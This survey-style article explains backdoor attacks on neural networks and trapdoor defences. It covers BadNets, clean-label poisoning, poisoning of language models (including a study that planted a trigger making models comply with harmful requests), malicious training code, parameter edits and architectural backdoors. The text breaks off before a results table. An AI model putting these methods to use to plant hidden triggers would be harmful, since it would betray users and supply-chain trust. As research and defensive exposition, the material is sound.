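# Backdoors and Trapdoors in Neural Networks and Their Effect on Clean Accuracy

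## What a backdoor in a neural network is

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that someone has planted in the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the model works as its user expects. A traffic-sign reader with a backdoor might name ordinary signs correctly but label any stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit. Security researchers also call this a Trojan. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020), which describes a tool for building such models, also uses "trapdoor" as a synonym, but that word is better kept for the narrower case of a trigger response that a model's owner plants as bait to recognise attacks on the model.

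People usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on ordinary examples. A backdoor is inactive on those examples, so the central question is whether high accuracy on them is any evidence about hidden behaviour.

### Classifiers, training and test sets

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. In a neural network the photograph enters as a list of numbers, the values of its pixels, and passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds further numbers called biases, and puts every result through a simple non-linear function $\phi$:

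$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ is the list that layer $i$ receives from the layer before it, and $a_i$, the activation vector, is the list that layer $i$ passes on. The last layer produces one probability for each label, and the classifier outputs the most probable label. The network's parameters, written $\theta$, are its weights and biases. A network for images can have millions of parameters.

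Training sets these parameters from examples that already carry the correct label. A loss function $L$ measures how far the network's output for an example $x_i$ lies from its label $y_i$, and the training algorithm looks for the parameters that make the total as small as it can:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

The sum includes every example the trainer put in the training set. If a few hundred of them pair a strange pattern with a wrong label, the algorithm fits those too, because the formula doesn't distinguish them from the other examples.

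A network can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers measure its accuracy on a test set of labelled examples held out from training. This accuracy estimates how well the network will do on new inputs of the same kind as the test inputs, but not on other kinds of input. A test set of ordinary road signs will rarely contain the sticker that an attacker has chosen.

### Two rates, counted on different inputs

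Suppose an attacker has trained a handwritten-digit classifier to output 7 whenever a small white square appears in the corner of the image. The square is the trigger and 7 is the target label.

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that a classifier gets right. If a backdoored classifier gets 9,890 of 10,000 right, its clean accuracy is 98.9%. If a comparable classifier without a backdoor gets 9,910 right, or 99.1%, the clean-accuracy drop is 0.2 percentage points.

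For the attack success rate, the tester sets aside the 1,000 real sevens and stamps the square on the other 9,000 images. If 8,730 of them come back as 7, the rate is 97%. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, leave out the target class in this way, and so does the formula in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026):

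$$\mathrm{ASR} = P\big(\hat{y}(T(x)) = y_t \mid y \neq y_t\big)$$

where $T(x)$ is the input with the trigger added, $\hat{y}$ the model's answer, $y$ the true label and $y_t$ the target label. The reason for the exclusion is simple. An honest classifier that ignored the square would still label nearly all the real sevens as 7, and so would seem to have an attack success rate of about 10%. Not everyone takes this precaution. The formula that Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* draws on the whole test set, which hardly changes the figure for a strong attack but flatters a weak one.

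Even with the sevens removed, some stamped images may be classified as 7 only because the square spoils them. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) accounts for this by also computing both rates for a matching clean model on the same triggered images. If the clean model classified 450 of the 9,000 images as 7, then five of the 97 percentage points would not be due to the backdoor.

Clean accuracy and attack success rate are not mathematically tied to each other, and in practice one can vary widely while the other stays the same. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) reports results for a single quadratic neuron trained on synthetic data, with nine combinations of trigger strength and share of poisoned examples. Clean accuracy was 93% in all nine, while the attack success rate ranged from 8% to 92%. A single neuron is far simpler than a working image classifier,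 but the result shows that clean accuracy can be a poor indicator of attack success rate.

### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was the first well-known demonstration of a backdoor in a deep network. Training a large network takes more computing power than most people own, so users commonly send the training data and the network's design to an outside firm, which returns the trained parameters. In the paper's scenario, the user does not fully trust the firm, so they keep a validation set that the firm never sees and accept the network only if its accuracy on that set reaches a level fixed beforehand.

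A malicious trainer has to produce a network that passes this check but still gives the wrong answer whenever the trigger is present. Adding a second network to detect the trigger would be easy, but the user specified the design and would notice the change. Gu and colleagues therefore asked whether a network of the specified design could use the same set of weights to classify ordinary inputs correctly and detect the trigger.

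Their first test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The honest network reached 99.5% accuracy on it. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in a corner that is always dark in the original images. They added copies of training images with the trigger and a false label, then retrained the network. They tried the single-pixel trigger with all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. Error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above the honest network's, and was sometimes slightly below it. On images with the trigger, the retrained network failed to output the attacker's chosen label at most 0.09% of the time.

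In a second, more telling version of the digit attack, the trigger made the network label each digit as the next one up. The network therefore still had to recognize the digit, rather than give a fixed answer whenever the trigger pixel appeared. Error on clean images averaged 0.48%, against 0.50% for the network without a backdoor, and error on triggered images was 0.56%.

The researchers then moved to photographs of American road signs, which the network had to sort into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and the aim was to have stop signs labelled as speed limits. Gu and colleagues report these figures, in per cent:

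| Network | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs labelled speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

The paper's introduction reports a drop of less than 1% in accuracy on clean images. That is right for the network with the yellow-square trigger, and the one with the flower trigger did slightly better than the clean network, but accuracy fell by 2.9 points with the bomb trigger. All three backdoored networks also got worse at recognising real speed-limit signs, the attack's target class, which the averages don't show. With the bomb trigger, accuracy on those signs fell by 12 points. A user who checked accuracy by class might have noticed, but without a clean network for comparison would have had little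 reason to suspect sabotage rather than a poor training run.

In another variant, the sticker triggered a random wrong label. Clean accuracy fell to 86.4%, and accuracy on stickered signs fell to 1.3%. A network without the backdoor also did worse on stickered signs, at 82.0%, so the sticker itself accounts for a small part of the drop. The researchers also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. A backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

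In their last experiment, Gu and colleagues tested what happens when a user downloads a finished network and adapts it to a new task. They took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The adapted network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for one adapted from a network without a backdoor. With the sticker present, the scores were 61.6% and 70.2%, so the backdoor survived in weakened form. Gu and colleagues could strengthen it by amplifying the neurons that responded to the sticker, but this lowered clean accuracy. In one such version, accuracy fell to 45.1% with the sticker and 68.3% without it.

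NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists BadNets as the first backdoor poisoning attack and notes that another group introduced triggers blended into the whole image at about the same time. Abbasi and colleagues describe later attacks that vary the trigger from image to image or edit the weights of finished models. The concern has also spread well beyond image classifiers. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model files can make coding agents serve an attacker. The 2017 figures are no guide to how much a present-day attack lowers accuracy on clean inputs. The situation has changed much less for a user who has a model made by someone else and a set of normal test inputs.

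### Three things that resemble a backdoor

An adversarial example also makes a classifier fail on an input that a person would read easily, but the attacker searches for a small change to the input that makes a finished network misclassify it, without altering the network. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in a non-malicious model. A backdoor attacker must have some influence over how the model is made, but can then choose the trigger and doesn't need to search for one during the attack. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Backdoor Learning* that the search for an adversarial example can require many queries to the model, which often makes it too slow for real-time use.

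A backdoor trigger can be hard to tell apart from a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that fools a network on many different images, because both have the same visible effect on the network's output. This caused practical problems in TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on finding backdoors. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, explain that the programme's testers had to make their models reasonably resistant to adversarial examples. Otherwise, when a detector found a patch that flipped a model's answers, the patch might have been exploiting a weakness that nobody had planted.

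Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. Poisoning also has an older, cruder use, which NIST traces to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. In a 2008 attack on spam filters, spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail taught the filter to throw out good messages. The aim was to make the whole system useless, and such an attack usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures because the damage is widespread. Someone planting a backdoor wants those figures to stay high. Poisoning can also target a few inputs chosen in advance. This may leave overall accuracy intact too, but it gives the attacker no trigger that works on new inputs.

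A model can also learn shortcuts that nobody intended it to learn. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the network may rely on the grass and fail to recognize a cow on a beach. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can still exploit it, and the TrojAI teams found that these accidental weaknesses complicate the search for planted ones.

### A trigger that nobody planted

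That last distinction is the hardest to maintain. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed that adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else could push a classifier towards the answer "tennis ball", even though it was trained on an unmodified copy of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. They also cite earlier work on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, in which adding antlers to other animals and objects made models more likely to answer "deer". These examples raise the question of whether such models have backdoors.

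*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor without requiring that anyone planted it. The definition has four conditions. The model must be accurate on normal inputs, the trigger must produce the intended wrong label, the same trigger must work on most of the inputs under attack, and a person looking at the altered input must still classify it as before. The paper reports 315 such "natural backdoors" in 56 normally trained models from the internet. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent about 94% of ImageNet's validation images to a single label. In a classifier that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, the word "tomatoes" could flip the label of 90% of the test reviews. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) also uses the term "natural backdoors", for backdoors in models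 that read program code.

The tennis ball is a doubtful case under the fourth condition. A photograph of a dog behind a tennis ball contains both, and a person allowed only one label might choose either "dog" or "tennis ball". Antlers are a better test, since a horse with antlers pasted on is still clearly a horse.

In a backdoor, someone plants the model's response to a trigger, but the trigger itself may be an object that was already in the images. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) identifies everyday objects that already appear beside other things in public image collections, and shows that relabelling those pictures is enough to turn the objects into triggers. This counts as a backdoor, even though nothing was added to any photograph, because someone changed the labels to produce the response. Khaddaj and colleagues planted a response without changing any labels. They pasted hats onto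 pictures of cats and kept the correct label, "cat". Models trained on those pictures then leaned towards "cat" when a hat appeared on something else.

The definition still works in the hard case, but it depends on what someone did and intended, and the data and the finished model may contain no evidence of either. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger cannot be told apart from a natural feature. Suppose two training sets are identical, but the hatted cats arrived by chance in one and were supplied by an attacker in the other. The same training run on either would give the same model. The difference may hardly matter to a user worried about misuse, since an attacker can exploit both, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to know whether a supplier cheated. An inspector who has only the model can at best show that some pattern forces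 some label.

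## How backdoors are put into a model

A trained classifier is the product of training data, a training program, an architecture (the network's layers and how they connect) and a set of parameters. An attacker who controls any one of these can plant a backdoor.

| What the attacker controls | What changes | Access needed | What keeps ordinary answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some examples, and often their labels | A way to add or alter examples | Normal examples still make up most of the data |
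| Training process | The loss, or how the program selects and prepares examples | Running the training, or getting code into it | The objective still includes the loss on normal examples |
| Finished parameters | Selected weights and biases | The model file, or the memory that holds it | The edits use neurons that matter little to ordinary inputs |
| Architecture | Extra operations in the network's definition | The code or file that defines the network | The extra operations do nothing without the trigger |

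### One objective for two tasks

The first two routes both rely on training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, treat a backdoor as a second task that the network learns alongside its main one. In its simplest form, the attacker's objective has two parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L\big(f_\theta(T(x_j)), y_t\big)$$

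The first part is the average loss on $n$ normal examples with their correct labels, as in ordinary training. The second is the average loss on $m$ examples with the trigger added, which is small when the network gives them the target label $y_t$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second part counts, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training. The network may never learn the trigger if $\lambda$ is too small. Too large a value may lower accuracy on normal examples while making the backdoor more reliable.

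The main task and the backdoor task conflict on any input that contains the trigger. For a stop sign with the attacker's sticker, the correct output is "stop" for the main task and "speed limit" for the backdoor task. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that inputs with the trigger must therefore be a small fraction of the model's usual inputs for it to do well on both.

An attacker who can only supply data can't set $\lambda$ directly, but can influence it through the number of poisoned examples. If the training program sums the losses of $n$ normal and $m$ poisoned examples with equal weight, dividing the total by $n$ gives the formula above with $\lambda = m/n$. With 500 poisoned examples and 50,000 normal ones, $\lambda$ is 0.01.

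### Poisoned training data

In the most direct form of poisoning, which BadNets used, the attacker takes examples from outside the target class, adds the trigger and relabels them as the target class. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) calls this a dirty-label attack. The attacker must be able to add examples to the training set, but doesn't need to see the model or take part in training.

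Wrong labels on poisoned images can reveal a backdoor attack. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to check a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 with the highest loss, and a person inspecting those 300 would find several plainly mislabelled.

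A clean-label attack adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct. To plant a backdoor in a hate-speech filter, for instance, the attacker could add the trigger to harmless posts and leave them labelled harmless. Training on such examples does little to make the network rely on the trigger, because it can classify a picture of a bird, for example, from the bird alone. When Turner and colleagues restricted the BadNets attack to correctly labelled images, it mostly failed. Even at a poisoning rate of 25%, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one target class.

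To solve this, they made the birds harder for a network to recognise while keeping them recognisable to people. One method used a generative network to shift each image slightly towards another class. The other altered the pixels to confuse a separate, already trained classifier. The trigger was then the easier cue to learn. Training also tends to make larger corrections for examples the network gets wrong, so these difficult images had more influence than ordinary ones. Both methods produced working backdoors.

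According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks, which keep the correct labels on poisoned examples, generally need more of those examples and still succeed less often than attacks that change labels. The gap may be narrowing, since *Checkerboard* (2026) reports an effective clean-label attack that needs few poisoned images and computes its trigger from a formula, without training a separate model first. It outperformed earlier clean-label attacks that also limited how much each image could change. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (Yasur, Lederer and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 clean-label methods for image classifiers.

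### Poisoned documents in language models

Large language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish, including someone trying to plant a backdoor. Earlier studies of this threat assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount to write for a large model.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the percentage of poisoned training data matters. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently,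 and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination three times.

The model was meant to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. To measure success, the researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. Perplexity is high when text is improbable, and they regarded an increase of more than 50 as a visible breakdown.

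The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. In the two-part objective, the weight on the backdoor was therefore more than twenty times smaller for the larger model, with no loss of effect. One possible reason is that ordinary documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to teach the model a different response to it. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the smaller share of poisoned documents.

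The same pattern appeared in two other settings. In the first, researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more poisoned examples when they were concentrated in fewer batches, perhaps because the model then had fewer separate updates in which to learn the behaviour.

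The second setting was fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. Without the trigger, the model still refused such requests.

The figure of 250 documents applies only to gibberish output, which the researchers chose partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, they did not plant the more dangerous behaviour of complying with harmful requests. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the safety training that commercial models later receive. In the Pythia experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor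 that switched the model's output to German. More complex behaviours might need more documents. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the study does not show that the number stays constant for much larger models.

### Control of the training process

An outside firm that trains a model for a customer can tune $\lambda$ by trial and error until the model does well on both tasks. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov studied a weaker attacker, who can only insert malicious code into a software library that other people use for training. This attacker never sees the data or the finished model, so they cannot tune $\lambda$ this way.

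One attack changes the code that computes the loss during training. The changed code makes copies of the training examples with the trigger added, computes the loss for the main task and the backdoor task, and uses the gradients (the directions in which each loss would move the parameters) to choose a balance between them. The stored dataset stays clean, so inspecting it would not reveal the backdoor. A careful reader of the code could find the change, but in 2020 the tests in three popular libraries checked only the shape of the loss, not its value.

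The same method can plant behaviour more elaborate than a fixed wrong label. In one experiment, a model that counted the faces in a photograph identified particular people when the trigger was present. In another, a model that rated film reviews labelled any review containing a certain name as positive. The attacker doesn't have to alter the input in that case, because some reviews already contain the name.

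Control of training also makes it possible to vary the trigger. A fixed trigger is the same pattern on every image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, write the triggered image as

$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m$$

where $p$ is the pattern, $m$ is a mask that sets where and how strongly it replaces the original pixels, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. In their own attack, $p$ depends on the image: a second network, the generator, produces a different pattern for each picture.

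In one attack, a generator that made a trigger for each image was trained together with the classifier on three kinds of input. Clean images kept their correct labels, and images with their own trigger received the attacker's target label. Images with a trigger made for a different image also kept their correct labels, which taught the classifier to ignore mismatched triggers. Another loss term penalised the generator for giving different images similar patterns, because without it the generator produced the same pattern for every image.

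On CIFAR-10, an image's own trigger produced the target label 99.3% of the time. With a trigger made for another image, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 94.7% on clean images to 88.2%, so the triggers were largely specific to their images. This matters for detection because many defences search for one pattern that works on every image.

Attackers can interfere with training in subtler ways. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which an attacker changed only the order of the training examples, and other work in which the attack was hidden in the routine that crops, flips or otherwise varies the images. Attackers can also exploit federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model by sending parameter updates to a server that combines them. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks in which a single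 participant plants a backdoor by sending a specially made update.

### Edits to finished parameters

An attacker who obtains a trained model can insert a backdoor by changing its parameters directly. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) showed in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that this requires neither the original training data nor further training. The attacker does need full access to the parameters and a small number of examples similar to the training data.

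The method uses neurons in a trained network that respond to arbitrary patterns and have little influence on its final answer. Hong and colleagues found candidates by switching off one neuron at a time and checking whether accuracy fell. They then changed weights so that some of these neurons responded strongly to the trigger, and connected them through the later layers to the target label. Ordinary inputs barely activate this path, so most answers stay the same. Across four image datasets, the attack had a success rate of at least 96% and lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points.

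Published evidence conflicts on how durable these edits are. Hong and colleagues designed theirs to withstand fine-tuning. But *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) reports that a handcrafted backdoor for German traffic signs disappeared after a single pass of fine-tuning on Belgian ones, while a BadNets backdoor faded more slowly.

Tampering with parameters can also spread to other models. Many developers start from a pre-trained encoder, a network that turns images into general-purpose features, and build their own classifier on it. Abbasi and colleagues cite attacks in which classifiers built on a backdoored encoder inherited its backdoor. They also describe attacks on the computer memory that holds a model, including one that succeeded by changing a single bit. In a related attack, the released model behaves harmlessly even when the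 trigger is present, and the backdoor becomes active only after a bit flips, so testing the released file would not reveal a working backdoor.

### Backdoors in the architecture

Retraining a network from scratch erases any backdoor stored in its parameters. Bober-Irizar and colleagues asked whether a backdoor could survive retraining if it were built into the architecture. Developers often copy a network's definition from public code and train it on their own data, so an attacker could publish an altered definition without changing the data or the parameters.

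The basic idea is to add a term to the activation vector $a_i$ of some layer:

$$\tilde{a}_i = a_i + s\,d(x)$$

Here $d(x)$ is a trigger detector built from fixed operations. It outputs 0 for ordinary inputs and 1 when the trigger is present. The vector $s$ is the disturbance the attacker adds to the layer.

Training changes only the learnable parameters, and the detector has none, so it responds to the trigger just as it did before training. On clean data $d(x)$ is always zero, so the added term changes neither the network's outputs nor its training updates, and the network doesn't learn to compensate for it.

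This holds only if the detector never responds to ordinary images and its input has a meaning the attacker knows in advance, such as the original pixels. If the detector sometimes responds to ordinary images, training can adjust the rest of the network to cancel its effect. If the detector's input has already passed through several retrained layers, the attacker can't predict what the trigger will look like there.

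Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested whether backdoors survive retraining. They took backdoored networks trained on CIFAR-10, reset all the weights and retrained the networks to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities. The BadNets and handcrafted backdoors disappeared, but the architectural one still reduced accuracy to chance whenever its checkerboard trigger was present. In the example they show, the network labelled every triggered face as Will Smith. The attacker could not choose that label, because the added term affected all the output labels in the same way.

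Langford and colleagues removed this limitation by building detectors from simple logic operations, which can be combined to recognise any chosen pattern. They described 12 types of architectural backdoor, half of which force a particular label. To check that the additions did not disturb training, they trained networks with and without the backdoors from the same random starting point, and the resulting weights were identical to the last bit. Retraining cannot remove such a backdoor while the user keeps the altered network definition, but replacing that definition with a clean one removes it.

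It is less certain whether a developer would notice the alteration. Langford and colleagues told 11 people that backdoors might be present, then gave them two minutes to look through each of several network definitions. The participants identified the backdoor in 37% of the cases where there was one, and often suspected harmless code. Langford and colleagues call this result anecdotal. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a later survey (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), describes the participants as professional reviewers, but they came from a university computer science department and most were undergraduates or doctoral students.

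Reading the source code would not reveal an alteration made later. Childress and colleagues describe ImpNet, an attack in which a malicious compiler inserts the detector while converting the network into a form a machine can run. They also report that a commercial scanner has flagged publicly shared models for structures resembling architectural backdoors, though no public analysis has shown that any of these structures can be triggered.

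*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic et al., 2026) extends the method to models that handle both images and text. The detector checks the text for a particular token. The vector $s$ is the average of the model's activation vectors over prompts that contain a chosen concept, such as violence or a brand, minus the average over prompts that don't. Adding the scaled difference pushes the model's output towards that concept. Because many services reuse the same text encoder, one altered copy could affect image generation, search and question answering at once. This version probably depends more on the original weights than the earlier ones do. The direction that represents "violence" in one trained model would have no particular meaning in a network retrained from a new random start, even though the detector would still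 work.

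## Trapdoors that catch adversarial examples

A model's owner can also plant triggers as a defense. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) trained triggers, which they call trapdoors, into their own classifiers as bait for people searching for adversarial examples. The idea comes from the honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable computer that a company puts on its network so that intruders attack it and reveal themselves.

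By 2020 attackers had defeated many other defences, including ones that hid the gradients attackers follow, retrained the network on adversarial examples, or looked for statistical oddities in the input. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that researchers later showed to be ineffective. Shan and colleagues suspected that nobody could stop attackers from finding adversarial examples, so they tried to control which ones attackers found.

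### Bait, signature and alarm

To make an adversarial example, an attacker takes a normal image $x$, say a stop sign, and looks for a small change $\epsilon$ that produces a chosen wrong label $y_t$. The usual method resembles training, except that the parameters stay fixed and the pixels move. At each step the attacker adjusts the pixels in the direction that most reduces the loss for the wrong label:

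$$\min_{\epsilon} \; L\big(f_\theta(x+\epsilon),\, y_t\big) \quad \text{with } \epsilon \text{ kept small}$$

The search for an adversarial example changes the input to reduce the attack's loss until the model's predicted label changes. In an ordinary network, this search can end at many different points. A trapdoor adds an artificial endpoint, which Shan and colleagues intended to be easier to reach than any of the natural ones.

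The owner first chooses a trigger $\Delta$ for each label that needs protection. To protect one label, Shan and colleagues used a square of random noise, six pixels wide, in the bottom right corner of the image. To protect every label, they gave each one its own set of five smaller squares scattered over the image. The patterns are faint because each affected pixel is usually 90% original image and 10% trigger, so a pixel with a brightness of 200 under a trigger pixel of 50 becomes 185.

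The owner then trains the network on normal images and on copies that contain a trigger and have that trigger's label. The training uses the same two-part objective as a backdoor attacker's. Shan and colleagues trained until each trigger produced its label on at least 97% of test images.

After training, the owner records what each trapdoor looks like from inside the network. This signature is the average activation vector over many images with the trigger added:

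$$S_\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\big[g(x+\Delta)\big]$$

Here $g(x)$ is the activation vector just before the network turns its scores into probabilities. When the network is in use, it first classifies an input as usual. A detector then compares the input's activation vector with the signature for the label the network has just given, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos\big(g(x), S_\Delta\big) = \frac{g(x)\cdot S_\Delta}{\|g(x)\|\,\|S_\Delta\|}$$

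Cosine similarity measures how similar the directions of two vectors are, regardless of their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1, while (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles, have a similarity of 0. The detector flags the input as adversarial if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

The owner sets the threshold using images known to be harmless. A threshold that 5% of them exceed gives a false positive rate of 5%. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless images.

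Trapdoors protect a network only by letting a detector recognise attacks afterwards. They don't make the network harder to fool. With the detector switched off, nearly all the attacks that Shan and colleagues tried on trapdoored networks succeeded more than 90% of the time, about as often as on the original networks.

### The same mechanism in the owner's hands

Without its detector, a trapdoored network is a network with a backdoor for every protected label. Trapdoors differ from backdoor attacks in who plants the trigger, why they plant it and who they hide it from.

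An attacker has to hide a backdoor from the model's users, but a model's owner can announce that the network contains trapdoors, as long as the details stay private. The owner wants attackers to trigger them, preferably without recognising them. Shan and colleagues assumed that attackers could read all the network's parameters but had no access to the training data or the detector. If the detector leaked, the owner would have to replace it and train new trapdoors.

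They also considered two kinds of better-informed attacker. A "skilled" attacker knows that the network contains trapdoors and that the detector examines activations, but doesn't know the trapdoor patterns. An "oracle" attacker knows the patterns exactly and can work out the signatures from them. Stamping a known trapdoor on an image would be a poor attack, since the detector is designed to flag the resulting activations.

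Attackers might also search the network for trapdoors with tools built to find backdoors. Shan and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, which looks for a few labels that are unusually easy to make the network predict. When every label had a trapdoor, it missed them all because no label stood out.

### What the theorems prove

Shan and colleagues support the defence with two theorems. The first assumes that adding the trigger to any input produces the trapdoor's label with probability at least $1-\mu$, where $\mu$ is small. If an attacker changes an image so that its activation vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector for the original image with the trigger added, the changed image also receives the trapdoor's label with probability at least $1-\mu$.

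That is roughly what one would expect without a proof. The network computes its answer from the activation vector, so two inputs with almost the same vector should get almost the same answer. The proof treats vectors that point in the same direction as nearly equal, although they can differ in length, as (3, 4) and (6, 8) do. This shortcut probably does little harm, since lengthening the vector seldom changes which label scores highest.

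The second theorem allows for the fact that the owner can train the trapdoor only on a limited collection of images, while attackers will start from others. It uses the total variation distance $\rho$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources of images assign to any event. The guarantee then weakens from $1-\mu$ to

$$1-(\mu+\rho)$$

If the trigger works on 97% of the owner's images and $\rho$ is 0.05, an attack that resembles the trapdoor should succeed on at least 92% of the attacker's images. $\rho$ is hard to measure for photographs. Shan and colleagues conclude that an owner should plant trapdoors using many varied images.

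According to both theorems, an input that resembles the trapdoor will succeed as an attack. The detector relies on the converse, that a successful attack input will resemble the trapdoor. This doesn't follow from the theorems, because other inputs may also succeed. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't prove attackers will always follow the trapdoors, and that resembling one is sufficient but not necessary for an attack. Their abstract is less careful and presents the resemblance as proved.

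An attack's search follows the slope of the loss at the current image, but a trapdoor can work perfectly without creating a slope that leads to it. Similarly, a ball on flat ground will not roll into a hole ten metres away, however deep the hole is. The proof of the first theorem does not account for this. It relies on the assumption that the trapdoor's success rate implies that the direction towards the trigger dominates the gradient.

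*Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors* (Zhang, Chang and Lee, 2020) gives a counterexample. The counterexample combines a classifier with a watermark decoder, a function that recognises hidden messages in images, and gives the decoder more weight as the watermark grows stronger. The combined model arguably meets the training goals for a trapdoor, yet attacks on it don't move towards the trapdoor. Presumably the watermark is so weak in an ordinary image that it has almost no effect on the slope there.

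Their own defence makes the slope part of the definition. A point $x_0$ is an "attractor" if, at every image $x$ in some region around it, the gradient of the function $\mathcal{L}$ that the attacker is optimising points almost straight at $x_0$:

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x),\; x_0 - x\big) \ge 1-\mu$$

Zhang and colleagues created attractors by adding a watermark decoder's output to the classifier's, this time with no shifting weight. On MNIST test images, the cosine similarity between the relevant gradient and the direction of the nearest attractor was above 0.8. Adding the decoder lowered clean accuracy from 99.3% to 98.9% on MNIST and from 90.1% to 90.0% on CIFAR-10. With the detector set to flag 0.5% of normal images, and a further step that tried to recover the correct label of each flagged image, accuracy was 98.6% on MNIST and 89.6% on CIFAR-10. They tested the design only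 against known attacks, and nobody had yet developed an attack specifically for it.

### Tests on four datasets

The theorems don't establish where attackers will end up, so the case for trapdoors depends on experiments. Shan and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10, a set of German traffic signs with 43 labels, and a face-recognition dataset of 1,283 people taken from YouTube videos. They ran six standard attacks, each aimed at a particular wrong label. One takes a single step along the gradient, another takes many small steps, and two look for the smallest change that works. The other two were designed to get past defences that hide or distort the gradient.

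They first checked whether the trapdoors affected what the attacks found. In a trapdoored traffic-sign network, adversarial examples were clearly more similar to the signature than normal images were. In the original network, which had no trapdoors, the two groups overlapped. This is good evidence that the trapdoors attracted these attacks, and that the detector was not just detecting a feature common to all adversarial examples.

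With a trapdoor for every label and a false positive rate of 5%, the results were as follows, in per cent:

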